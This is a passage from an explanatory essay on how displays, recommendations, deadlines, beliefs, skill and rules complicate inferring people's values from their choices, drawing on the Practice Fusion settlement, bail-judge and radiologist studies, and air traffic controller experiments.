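If the designer hides the light reading, the controller chooses the turn. An analyst who has both readings will assume that the controller turned at a probability of 0.22 and conclude that the controller considers a failed climb more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless turn, when the true ratio is 3. With a record of what the display showed, the analyst would use 0.33 and correctly conclude that the ratio is above 2.

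Finally, software can impose a deadline that the situation doesn't. In the original conflict, the aircraft would pass too close in six minutes, but the controller had only twenty seconds to choose. If controllers lean towards the recommended action, a shorter countdown produces more acceptances without changing anyone's preferences. An analyst who took the deadline for granted would read the extra acceptances as approval. The choice record should therefore include both the time the situation allowed and the time the display allowed.

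### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion developed software for electronic health records, including alerts that advise doctors on treatment. On January 27, 2020, it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted that it had solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using its software to influence doctors' prescriptions of opioid painkillers.

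Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) reports that a sponsor paid the record company nearly $1 million for an alert that would prompt doctors to prescribe the sponsor's extended-release opioids. The settlement refers to the sponsor as "Pharma Co. X".

Sponsors influenced when an alert appeared as well as which product it promoted. Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations* reports that drug companies helped set the criteria for when an alert appeared, and that the alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards. In some cases Practice Fusion let the companies draft the wording, according to DocWire News' *Electronic Health Records Company Practice Fusion Inc. to Pay $145 Million*.

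ArentFox Schiff's *Health Information Technology Developer to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Kickback Allegations* describes a two-part settlement. Practice Fusion agreed to pay over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends a prosecution while the company meets certain terms. It also agreed to pay $118.6 million to settle civil allegations, without admitting liability for them. RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* reports that Allscripts, another health-software company, bought Practice Fusion in February 2018 and announced in August 2019 that it had set aside $145 million for the investigations.

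Court documents put the number of alerts at more than 230 million between 2016 and 2019, according to MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*. DocWire News reports that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" between 2014 and 2019 after receiving alerts that drug companies had helped to design. We can't tell from this how many of those prescriptions the alerts caused, because an alert about pain treatment will tend to appear for patients in pain, and doctors would have prescribed opioids to some of them anyway.

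An analyst with the full records might be able to estimate the alerts' effect from the criteria that triggered them. If an alert appeared only for patients with a pain score of 5 or more, for example, the analyst could compare prescriptions for patients just above and below that cutoff. Without such a comparison, an analyst could conclude from a log of alerts and prescriptions that doctors cared a lot about relieving pain and little about addiction, when some were responding to an advertisement that looked like medical advice.

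### Systems that learn from choices they have shaped

Steering becomes harder to detect when a system uses past choices to decide what to recommend. Suppose a controller is indifferent between actions A and B but accepts the system's recommendation 70% of the time. The system starts by recommending A, then reviews the data every 100 cases and recommends whichever action the controller has chosen more often. The first 100 cases will contain about 70 choices of A and 30 of B. The system will infer that the controller prefers A and keep recommending it, even though its own recommendation caused the difference.

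The evidence looks strong because a controller choosing by coin toss would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 less than once in 10,000 sets of 100 cases. In a logit model with k at 0.2 per minute, A would appear better by about four minutes of delay. Another 100 cases with the same recommendation would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

If the system updates after every case, B may take the lead by chance and become the recommended action, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system recommends A whenever the totals are equal. From a tie, A goes ahead 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Whichever action goes ahead has a 4 in 7 chance of never losing its lead. In the long run, the system has a 70% chance of settling on A and a 30% chance of settling on B.

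If 100 identical controllers each used a system that adapted to them, after many cases about 70 would appear to prefer A and about 30 would appear to prefer B. Each would choose the apparent favourite about 70% of the time. An analyst might report that the two groups have different values, although they differed only by luck in the first few cases.

The system can also get a real preference wrong. Suppose a controller prefers B, and so accepts recommendations of B 80% of the time but recommendations of A only 60% of the time. A system that starts by recommending A and reviews its data every 100 cases will record about 60 choices of A, and will almost certainly keep recommending it. Operators can correct such a system only by rejecting its advice more than half the time.

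Analysts need a log of the recommendation shown with each choice, but if the system always recommends A, they still can't separate a preference for A from a tendency to follow advice. The recommendation has to vary, ideally at random in a simulator. Suppose the system recommends B in 20 of the 100 cases. The indifferent controller then chooses A in 56 of the 80 cases where the system recommends A and in 6 of the 20 where it recommends B. The total is still 62 choices of A to 38 of B, so the system would repeat its mistake if it only counted choices. But the controller follows the recommendation 70% of the time whether it is A or B, which shows that the controller has no preference between them.

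### Which choices should count

An analyst can respond to steering by setting aside the manipulated choices and inferring preferences from the rest. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) sets out a general method for this, which is the source of the rule that gave the wrong result for the supermarket shopper. The analyst first decides which choice situations to admit as evidence. Then x ranks above y if both were available in at least one admitted situation and the person never chose y in an admitted situation where x was available.

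Bernheim and Rangel proposed this rule as a criterion for welfare, but an analyst can also apply it to an operator's values in a role. Here are four invented choices by one controller.

| Situation | Menu | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation or countdown | Turn, climb, turn eastbound | Climb |
| No recommendation or countdown | Turn, turn eastbound | Turn |
| Decoy added | Turn, climb, late turn | Turn |
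| Turn recommended, three-second countdown | Turn, climb | Turn |

If we admit all four, the turn and the climb both rank above turning the eastbound aircraft, but we can't rank the turn against the climb, because the controller has chosen each when the other was available. If we exclude the decoy and the countdown, the controller never chooses the turn when the climb is available. The climb then ranks first, the turn second, and turning the eastbound aircraft third.

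An analyst who distrusted choices made without advice might exclude the first two situations instead, and the turn would then rank above the climb. Because the exclusions decide the result, the analyst should settle on them before looking at the choices.

If the rule admits a choice from a menu of three actions, their rankings cannot form a cycle. In a cycle, each action would rank below one of the others, so the controller could not have chosen any of them.

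But the rule is very sensitive to mistakes. If a controller chooses the climb in 99 cases and the turn in one, the rule leaves the two unranked. Once two actions have appeared together, further cases can only remove the ranking between them. For hurried operators, an analyst would have to relax "never" to something like "rarely" and set a threshold for it.

Goldin and Reck raise the more practical problem that researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame and so can't tell which choices are consistent. They add that excluding choices made in some situations works well if the researcher knows of a situation where everyone chooses what they most prefer, but they see little reason to expect one with defaults or ordering. A list has to have some order, so an analyst can't look for an unordered menu.

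### Using a model of how people choose

Rubinstein and Salant favour starting with a model of how people choose and working out what each choice reveals under that model. Suppose a controller chooses the turn when it is first on the list and the climb when the climb is first. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the two actions unranked. If we know that the controller takes the first acceptable action, we can conclude that both are acceptable, which is more informative.

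A model can also keep an analyst from being confidently wrong. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who always picks the worst option. This person's choices never contradict each other, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank all the options in exactly the wrong order. Only knowledge of how the person chooses could reveal the error, unless the analyst excluded those choices for some other reason.

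The right model is hard to find. A controller who takes the top action without reading it would make the same two choices as one who stops at the first acceptable action, but the first controller's choices would reveal nothing about the actions. Goldin and Reck warn that conclusions about preferences can depend on which model the researcher picks, even when it is hard to tell the models apart using the data. They also cite work by Benkert and Netzer showing that in some cases even a complete model of behaviour isn't enough to recover preferences.

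In this example, a simulator experiment could distinguish between the models. If the experimenter puts a plainly unsuitable action at the top of the menu, a controller who stops at the first acceptable action will skip it, while one who takes the top action without reading it will choose it. An ordinary log is unlikely to include such a case, because a good system doesn't put unsuitable actions first.

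### Whether there is a hidden ranking to recover

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question attempts to recover a person's true preferences from distorted choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that much of behavioural welfare economics treats a person as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that causes mistakes. In their view, economists have not shown that such preferences exist.

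A cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which one is displayed more prominently. Even if he reasoned perfectly, his choice might still depend on the display, because reasoning alone doesn't determine which dessert he should want. It would then be a mistake to treat one of the choices as his true preference and the other as an error.

A controller might similarly have no settled view on whether avoiding one point of risk is worth two minutes or three. Removing the decoy would then change the choice without revealing a hidden weight. The petrol experiment suggests that this matters most for close decisions. People moved towards the cheaper offer once they had time, but the decoy's effect lasted when the main offers were equally good. An analyst can reasonably treat the steered choice as a mistake when a manual or clear evidence makes one action better, but this is much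 harder to justify when the role leaves the trade-off to the operator's judgement.

Bernheim replies in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021) that his approach doesn't need an inner rational agent. He accepts that people may form judgements on the spot, and that these may depend on context. The analyst respects those judgements unless there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, and treats any remaining conflict as real ambiguity.

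This reply avoids assuming a hidden ranking, but it also limits which choices an analyst can exclude. A controller who sees only the heavy reading has a mistaken picture of the climb, and one with three seconds may not have read the menu, so the analyst can justify excluding both choices. But a controller who chooses the turn because of a decoy may have understood every action. In the earlier table, we would exclude the choice made under the countdown but keep the one made with the decoy, and the turn and the climb would remain unranked.

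An analyst can still learn something from these choices. In the earlier calculation, decoys moved the estimated weight from 1 to 3. The analyst can report that range and predict that the controllers would, on the whole, accept half a minute of delay to avoid a point of risk but refuse five minutes.

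## Separating values from beliefs, skill and orders

Suppose a controller reads every action, has time to compare them, and uses a display that isn't arranged to steer the choice. The controller tells the northbound aircraft to climb when the true probability of a slow climb is below 0.40, and to turn when it is higher. By the threshold rule, this controller counts a failed climb as 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as bad as a needless turn.

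That calculation assumes the controller knows the true probability. A controller who underestimates how often heavy aircraft climb slowly might see a true risk of 0.40 as 0.25. This controller counts a failed climb as 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as bad, but makes exactly the same choices.

Many other pairs of values and beliefs fit too. The odds of a slow climb are its probability divided by the probability of a quick one, so a true risk of 0.40 means odds of 2/3. If the controller always multiplies the true odds by b, then

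cost ratio = 1.5 / b.

| b | Perceived risk when the true risk is 0.40 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 6 |

Every row predicts the same choice in every case, so a longer log would help us locate the switch at 0.40 more precisely but would not help us determine which row is right.

### Hausman's argument from belief

This dependence on beliefs underlies one of the main philosophical objections to revealed preference. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the notion is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks its defenders were right to want economics to be testable, but mistook this for a requirement to avoid all reference to unobservable mental states. He finds the mistake especially clear in game theory, where a player's best move usually depends on what the player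 expects the others to do, so an observer can infer little about what the player wants from the move alone.

Beck (2024) sets out the argument in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* with an example from Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what Sam does next. To infer the preference, the observer has to know what Sam thought was on the spoon, which would be unnecessary if preferences were only patterns of choice.

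Beck rejects Thoma's reply that the option should be described as Sam saw it, along with other recent defences of revealed preference. Berneman's *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* (2016) goes further and argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the chooser's beliefs, because beliefs and preferences together are not sufficient for a choice. An operator who accepts a recommendation out of habit might be an example.

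### Testing whether any values fit: bail judges

An analyst who can't observe beliefs can assume they are accurate and check whether any values would then explain the choices. Rambachan (2024) devised such a test in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* and applied it to New York City judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. A judge can err by detaining someone who would have returned to court or by releasing someone who fails to appear.

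A judge's beliefs are accurate here if they match the true rate of missing court on average within each recorded category of defendants. The judge may also know things about a defendant that the record leaves out. If a judge with accurate beliefs uses one threshold, everyone released has a risk at or below it, and everyone detained has a risk at or above it. Released defendants in one category therefore can't miss court more often than detained defendants in another category would have. Rambachan calls a violation of this a misranking.

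Nobody observes whether detained defendants would have appeared in court, but the analyst can set limits on how many would have. Judges in New York receive cases roughly at random within a courtroom and shift, and some judges are more lenient than others.

In an invented example, lenient judges release 90% of the defendants in one category, and 18% of the whole category miss court after release. Anywhere from none to all of the detained 10% might also have missed court, so if everyone were released, between 18% and 28% of the category would miss court. A stricter judge releases 60% of similar defendants, and 10% of the whole category miss court after release. The 40% this judge detains must account for the other 8 to 18 percentage points, so between 20% and 45% of them would have missed court if released.

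Suppose the stricter judge also releases some defendants in a second category, and half of them miss court. No single threshold can explain both these releases and the earlier detentions, because the releases require a threshold of at least 0.50 and the detentions require one of at most 0.45.

This only works if the judge applies the same threshold to both categories. Rambachan lets a defendant's race, age or type of charge change how much the judge minds each mistake, but assumes that other characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the risk. Without this assumption, the judge could have a different threshold for every category, and almost any choices would fit the model. Any choices would also fit if we set no limits on what detained defendants would have done, because the judge might have known exactly who would fail to appear.

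Rambachan's 2022 working paper tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, at least 5,000 each. He sorted defendants into tenths by predicted risk, using a machine-learning model trained on the defendants that other judges had released.

| Characteristics that may change how the judge weighs mistakes | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
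| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The corrected figures correspond to between five and eight of the 25 judges. For these judges, accurate predictions don't fit with any values that the assumptions allow, including a bias against defendants of a particular race or age. (Allowing more kinds of values should make the test easier to pass, so the higher figures in the last row probably come from the way the cases were grouped.)

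The largest misrankings all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. The judges who failed seem to have reacted too little to the difference between these groups. In one of Rambachan's examples, the true risks in two categories are 20% and 80%, so the odds differ by a factor of sixteen. A judge who believes the risks are 33% and 67% sees the odds differ by only a factor of four, and so does a judge who believes they are 43% and 75%. The method gives both judges the same score because it measures how strongly their beliefs respond to the facts but can't determine the level of risk they believe in.

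Underreaction is only one kind of error. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, suggests that judges may also respond to irrelevant cues, or combine relevant ones badly when they rely on intuition, though simple rules of thumb can be surprisingly accurate.

A judge who passes the test may still have inaccurate beliefs. Suppose the riskiest category of released defendants misses court 25% of the time, and the lowest upper limit on the miss rate for any category of detained defendants is 40%. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, the threshold is between 0.25 and 0.40, and the judge considers a missed court date between 1.5 and 3 times as bad as a needless detention. But a judge who halves the odds of a missed court date in every case would also pass, and would look like an accurate judge with half that judge's true cost ratio. The controller who mistakes 0.40 for 0.25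 would pass for the same reason. The test can detect only errors that differ between categories.

Rambachan's test can also find a prediction mistake where there was none. A judge who learns that a defendant is the only carer of a young child may accept a higher risk because detention would do more harm. The test allows for unrecorded facts that affect the risk, but not for those that affect how harmful detention would be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives some idea of how much a record can leave out. The study checked a sample of seemingly unexplainable bail decisions from Harris County against hearing records and other documents. Every one was explained by an error in the data or a form, charges from outside the county, or details that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked.

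A judge who detains people to punish them for a long record would also break the assumption about costs. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021), which estimates individual magistrates' trade-offs, disregards the possibility that anyone uses bail punitively. If some magistrates do, their wish to punish will appear in the estimates as something else, such as a strong dislike of missed court dates.

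### When skill looks like tolerance for missed cases

Two operators with the same values can act differently because one is better at telling cases apart. Researchers who compare doctors have often assumed that doctors don't differ in this way. For example, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, attribute differences in how often doctors order scans to their patients' likely benefit and to the doctors' own tendency to test. This assumes that all doctors are equally good at ranking patients. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2017) assumed the opposite, that doctors differ in skill but share the same preferences.

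Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, allow both to vary. They study radiologists who decide from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. In their model, each patient has a hidden severity score, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and has pneumonia if the score is above a cutoff v. The radiologist sees only a noisy version of the score, and the correlation between the two, α, measures the radiologist's skill.

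A missed case is β times as bad as a needless diagnosis, so the radiologist should diagnose pneumonia if its probability is at least 1/(1 + β). This happens when the noisy score is above

τ = (v − z√(1 − α²)) / α

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with a share β/(1 + β) below it. Both α and β affect τ, so a difference in diagnosis rates could come from either.

Suppose that 5% of patients have pneumonia and that two radiologists both consider a missed case 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis.

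| | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Skill (α) | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Patients diagnosed | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Patients with missed pneumonia | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Weight on missed cases that an observer infers from the diagnosis rate, assuming both have a skill of 0.85 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

A less skilled radiologist is more often unsure, and diagnoses more patients to be safe. An observer who assumes that all radiologists are equally skilled will conclude that this one is more worried about missed cases.

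The real data show the same pattern. Chan and colleagues' 2021 working paper covers 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where patients are assigned to radiologists roughly at random. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if an undiagnosed patient came back with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their tolerance for missed cases.

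If two radiologists see similar patients, and one both diagnoses more of them and misses more cases, that one must be less skilled. This comparison ranks some radiologists by skill without the formula for τ, but the researchers needed the full model to estimate how much skill and values vary.

| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (α) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Weight on a missed case (β) | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |

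If every radiologist had average skill, diagnosis rates would vary 39% less and miss rates 78% less. If they instead all gave missed cases the average weight, diagnosis rates would vary 29% less, but miss rates would vary about as much as before.

Confusing skill with values could lead to harmful policies. A hospital that attributed differences in doctors' diagnosis rates to their values might make them all use the same cutoff for diagnosis. According to the model, even the best such cutoff would make patients worse off overall, because the additional missed cases would outweigh the needless diagnoses avoided.

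The estimates depend on how patients are assigned to radiologists. The researchers found small imbalances in the full sample, but got similar results from 44 sites where assignment looked close to random. The researchers also assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and that radiologists know how common pneumonia is and how skilled they are.

The data can separate radiologists' skill from their choice of cutoff, but if they can be wrong about their own skill, the cutoff could come from either values or overconfidence. The working paper includes a version of the model in which all radiologists give missed cases the same weight but may misjudge their skill. A radiologist with a skill of 0.85 who knows their own skill and considers a missed case 5.2 times as bad as a needless diagnosis will diagnose 9.3% of patients in the earlier example. If the same radiologist thought their skill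 was 0.93 and considered a missed case 6.7 times as bad, they would choose the same cutoff, diagnose the same patients and miss the same cases.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These methods all assume something about how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no method can avoid this. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's *policy* π, the action they would take in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function explain the behaviour if

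p(R) = π.

A planner can be any function from rewards to policies. So we can pick any reward function, add a planner that produces the person's policy π whatever the reward, and explain the behaviour perfectly. Watching the person for longer can't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They construct three absurd explanations, which for a controller would look like this:

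| What the controller wants | How the controller chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Does what this controller does, regardless of any wants |
| To do exactly what this controller does in each situation | Picks the best action |
| To avoid exactly what this controller does in each situation | Picks the worst action |

Each requires a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation also has to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than these.

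Every sensible explanation of a controller's choices has an equally simple opposite. If a controller seems to want little delay and risk and to be fairly good at achieving both, the opposite explanation is that the controller wants delay and danger and is just as bad at achieving them. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back leaves the choices unchanged. Rubinstein and Salant's person who always picks the worst option is an example.

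These results hold for programming languages in which such basic steps take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are considerably longer than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They don't prove this, but argue that a realistic account of someone's biases needs many details that the behaviour alone doesn't supply. People's judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and can change when someone hears an argument for the other side. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the controller wants safety or danger.

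We can rule out that a controller wants danger because of what we know about controllers and their job, not because of the log. In practice, the difficulty is in separating more similar explanations, such as a cost ratio of 1.5 with accurate beliefs and a cost ratio of 3 with overly optimistic beliefs.

### What an analyst can add to the choices

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small number of them, together with enough data, will suffice. For operators, one could be that nobody wants a collision for its own sake, and another that a controller's weights stay the same from one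 shift to the next.

Knowing an operator's biases can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work in which Owain Evans and colleagues (2015) infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. If we treat every mistake as random noise, we can misread a repeated mistake as a preference. If we knew from other evidence that controllers judge the odds of a slow climb to be half what they are, we could set b to 0.5 and infer a cost ratio of 3. But if this controller was well calibrated, we would infer twice the true ratio, and a longer log would make us more confident in the wrong answer.

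Measuring the controller's own beliefs would be better. In a simulator, the analyst could ask for the probability of a slow climb before each choice. A bet gives the controller a reason to answer carefully. The analyst offers a choice between winning a prize if the aircraft climbs slowly and winning the same prize with a known chance, such as 25%, then varies that chance until the controller has no preference. That chance is the controller's perceived probability of a slow climb, as long as they have nothing else to gain or lose from how the aircraft climbs.

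An analyst can also check stated probabilities against what happens. If aircraft that a controller gives a 25% chance of climbing slowly do so 40% of the time, the controller is too optimistic, and the ratio of 3 is the right one. Stated reasons are harder to check. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

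Another approach is to correct the belief and see whether the choices change. Suppose the display starts to show an accurate probability, and the controller trusts it. A controller with a cost ratio of 1.5 will still choose to climb at risks up to 0.40, but one who had mistaken 0.40 for 0.25 will now climb only at risks up to 0.25.

### Protocol, liability and duty

An operator's choices may reveal more about their instructions than their values, even when an analyst knows exactly what the operator believed. Suppose a manual tells controllers to climb whenever the displayed risk is 0.30 or lower, and to turn otherwise. A controller who obeys will appear to consider a failed climb 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a needless turn. But that ratio reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the manual, perhaps a manager under pressure to reduce delays.

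Now suppose that the controller personally considers a failed climb three times as bad. At a risk of 0.28, the controller's expected loss is 0.84 for the climb and 0.72 for the turn. Obeying the manual therefore adds 0.12 to the expected loss, which the controller may well accept to avoid breaking a rule. If the controller climbs, we learn only that breaking the rule would have seemed worse than this added loss. If the controller breaks the rule and turns, we learn that their own ratio is above 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. As with recommendations, we learn more when the controller departs from the rule than when they follow it.

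An analyst can use the log to look for signs that controllers are following a rule. If controllers are using their own judgement, they should switch at somewhat different risks. If they all switch at a risk of 0.30, and all move to 0.20 the week the manual changes, they are almost certainly following the manual. Some may also agree with it, especially after years of training, so the analyst should pay most attention to cases the manual doesn't cover.

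Some rules limit which outcomes an operator may consider. Rambachan notes that judges in New York's pretrial system are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. A judge who also worries about new crimes might detain a defendant who would have come to court, and this could look like a poor prediction in the test. Rambachan therefore repeated the analysis, counting either failure to appear or rearrest as the bad outcome, and found similar results.

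Liability makes one of the mistakes worse for the operator, who can face a lawsuit or an inquiry after a bad outcome even if no system gave any advice. Deviation costs, by contrast, apply only to departures from advice. The controller who switches at a perceived risk of 0.25 appears to have a cost ratio of 3, but if a failed climb leads to an inquiry that the controller dreads as much as one needless turn, the failed climb itself counts for only 2. Chan and colleagues' average weight of 6.71 could likewise include both the radiologists' concern for patients and their fear of being sued over a missed case. Comparing choices before and after a change in liability rules could help separate the two.

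Operators may also act from a sense of duty. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguishes *sympathy* from *commitment*. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping it would make you feel better. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. A person acting from commitment may choose an option they expect will leave them worse off than another available one.

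A medic who stays with a patient for hours after a shift, expecting to be exhausted and miserable the next day, may be acting from commitment. An observer who assumes that people choose what is best for themselves would conclude that the medic is better off staying, though the medic believes the opposite. Sen also counts some choices that serve both duty and self-interest as commitment, if the person would have chosen the same way had the two conflicted. So even when an operator benefits from a choice, that benefit may not explain it.

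We can infer what operators value in their role even when they act from duty. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman defends the view that preferences are total comparative evaluations, which take in everything that matters to the person. On that view, the medic prefers to stay because the patient's needs outweigh the lost sleep. The choice is evidence of how much weight the medic gives to patients, but not of the medic's welfare.

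Our conclusions about the controller who switches at a true risk of 0.40 therefore depend on what else we know. Each row of the table adds one fact to those in the rows above.

| What the analyst knows besides the choices | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|
| The true risks | The controller switches at a true risk of 0.40 |
| The controller perceives that risk as 0.25 | A failed climb counts as 3 times as bad as a needless turn, including any blame |
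| The controller dreads the blame as much as one needless turn | The failed climb itself counts as twice as bad |
| No rule dictated the choices | The weight of 2 is the controller's own in the role |

We can make some comparisons without knowing the controller's beliefs. Suppose the same controller switches at a true risk of 0.40 for cargo flights and 0.30 for passenger flights. The cost ratio is then 1.5/b for cargo and about 2.33/b for passengers. If the controller misjudges both kinds of flight to the same degree, b cancels when we divide one ratio by the other. Relative to a needless turn, a failed climb counts for about 56% more when the aircraft is carrying passengers, though part of that increase may come from a greater fear of blame.

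## Two tests with professionals: air traffic control and battlefield triage

A controller whose choices come from settled values should usually accept advice that repeats what they did in the same conflict a few weeks earlier. MUFASA, a European research project, tested this with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment and most of the follow-up work.

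### Controllers judging their own solutions

In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts without advice. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times real speed, and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, hidden among other traffic. Controllers could change an aircraft's heading or speed but not its altitude. The researchers used each conflict four times, rotating the map and renaming the exit points so that nobody would recognise it.

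In the fourth week, the same controllers met the same conflicts again, with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently, by acting on the other aircraft, changing speed instead of heading, or turning the opposite way. Both kinds of advice worked, and the researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it, and after rejecting it they could enter their own solution. They said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their earlier solutions.

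| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Agreement rating (standard deviations from average) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The overall differences in acceptance, agreement and response time are all statistically significant (p = 0.005, 0.001 and 0.007). But the result that attracted most attention was that controllers turned down their own solutions about a quarter of the time. The count is 61 of 256 cases (23.8%) on TU Delft's project page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, and 64 (25%) in Westin's thesis, where it fits the other totals.

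An acceptance was weak evidence of a controller's own preference. Controllers accepted 337 pieces of advice, and 192 of those (57%) matched their own earlier solutions. Since half of all the advice did, an acceptance raised the probability of a match from 50% to only 57%. A rejection lowered it to 37%. Controllers accepted more than half of the solutions that differed from their own, so an acceptance mostly meant that the advice was good enough.

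The response times are harder to interpret. Controllers answered faster when the advice was their own solution, which could mean they preferred it more strongly. But they were also faster to reject their own solutions than to reject a colleague's. Westin found this puzzling, because a solution far from the controller's own approach should be easy to dismiss. He suggests that some of the supposedly familiar solutions had become a poor match, perhaps because the controller had since learned to do better. Alternatively, people may judge an action faster if they have thought of it before, whether they accept or reject it. In that case, some of the difference in speed reflects familiarity instead of preference.

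Controllers also accepted more advice in busy traffic (74.6%) than in quiet traffic (57.0%), and rated it higher. Westin suggests that busy controllers may not have fully evaluated the advice. That is plausible, but the busy and quiet scenarios contained different conflicts, so the advice may have been better in the busy ones. If busy controllers had stopped telling good advice from bad, the gap between their responses to their own solutions and to their colleagues' should have shrunk. The gap in agreement ratings did shrink, from 0.61 to 0.33 standard deviations, though this could be chance (p = 0.095). The gap in acceptance was slightly larger in busy traffic.

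The 15-second limit probably put little pressure on the controllers, since they typically answered in five or six seconds and seldom ran out of time. The faster clock and the surrounding traffic were more likely to have made them hurry.

### Why controllers might reject their own solutions

A controller who rejects their own solution because a machine proposed it would violate the assumption that advice never provokes defiance. But the experiment can't show this, because the controllers had advice in every scenario of the later session. If they would have changed their solution in 40% of cases without advice, then rejecting a quarter of their old solutions would mean that the advice had, if anything, made them more consistent.

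The controllers also had reasons to change their minds. The unadvised session always came first, and they saw a performance score after every run, so they could have learned that an earlier solution caused too much delay. That would have changed their beliefs but not their values. And some of the "own" solutions weren't exact copies, because the researchers built them by averaging the patterns in a controller's repeated solutions (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*).

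The project then ran follow-up experiments to test three explanations: that controllers are inconsistent, that they distrust the source, and that they don't understand the advice.

*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) tested how consistently controllers resolve the same conflict. Nine trainees and five experienced controllers in Sweden resolved it four times, in disguised form and without advice. Two aircraft approached each other at a right angle, at the same speed and the same distance from the crossing point, so neither was the obvious one to move.

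Eight of the 14 people acted first on one aircraft twice and on the other twice. Three chose the same aircraft all four times, and the other three did so three times out of four. If they had all tossed coins, we would expect about five people in the first group, two in the second and seven in the third. So their choices of aircraft were no more consistent than chance.

The same choices look more consistent when described in other ways. In the paper on all three explanations, Westin and colleagues also looked at whether people moved one aircraft or both, which aircraft passed behind, and whether the aircraft they moved first went in front of the other or behind it. By at least one description, everyone was consistent at least three times out of four.

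Random choices would usually meet that standard too. Someone who tossed one coin to choose the aircraft and another to choose a left or right turn would have a 91% chance of making at least three matching choices by aircraft, by direction, or by passing in front or behind. Requiring all four choices to match gives more convincing evidence. Ten of the 14 did this by at least one description, while only about five of 14 coin-tossers would do so by those three. So there was some real consistency, but the analyst had to search for the right way to describe it.

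The most useful description of a controller's choice may be whether one aircraft passes in front of or behind the other. Eleven people favoured one of the two on at least three occasions, including all five experienced controllers, who disagreed about which was better. Westin's thesis similarly concludes from all three sets of simulations that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as the direction or size of the turn.

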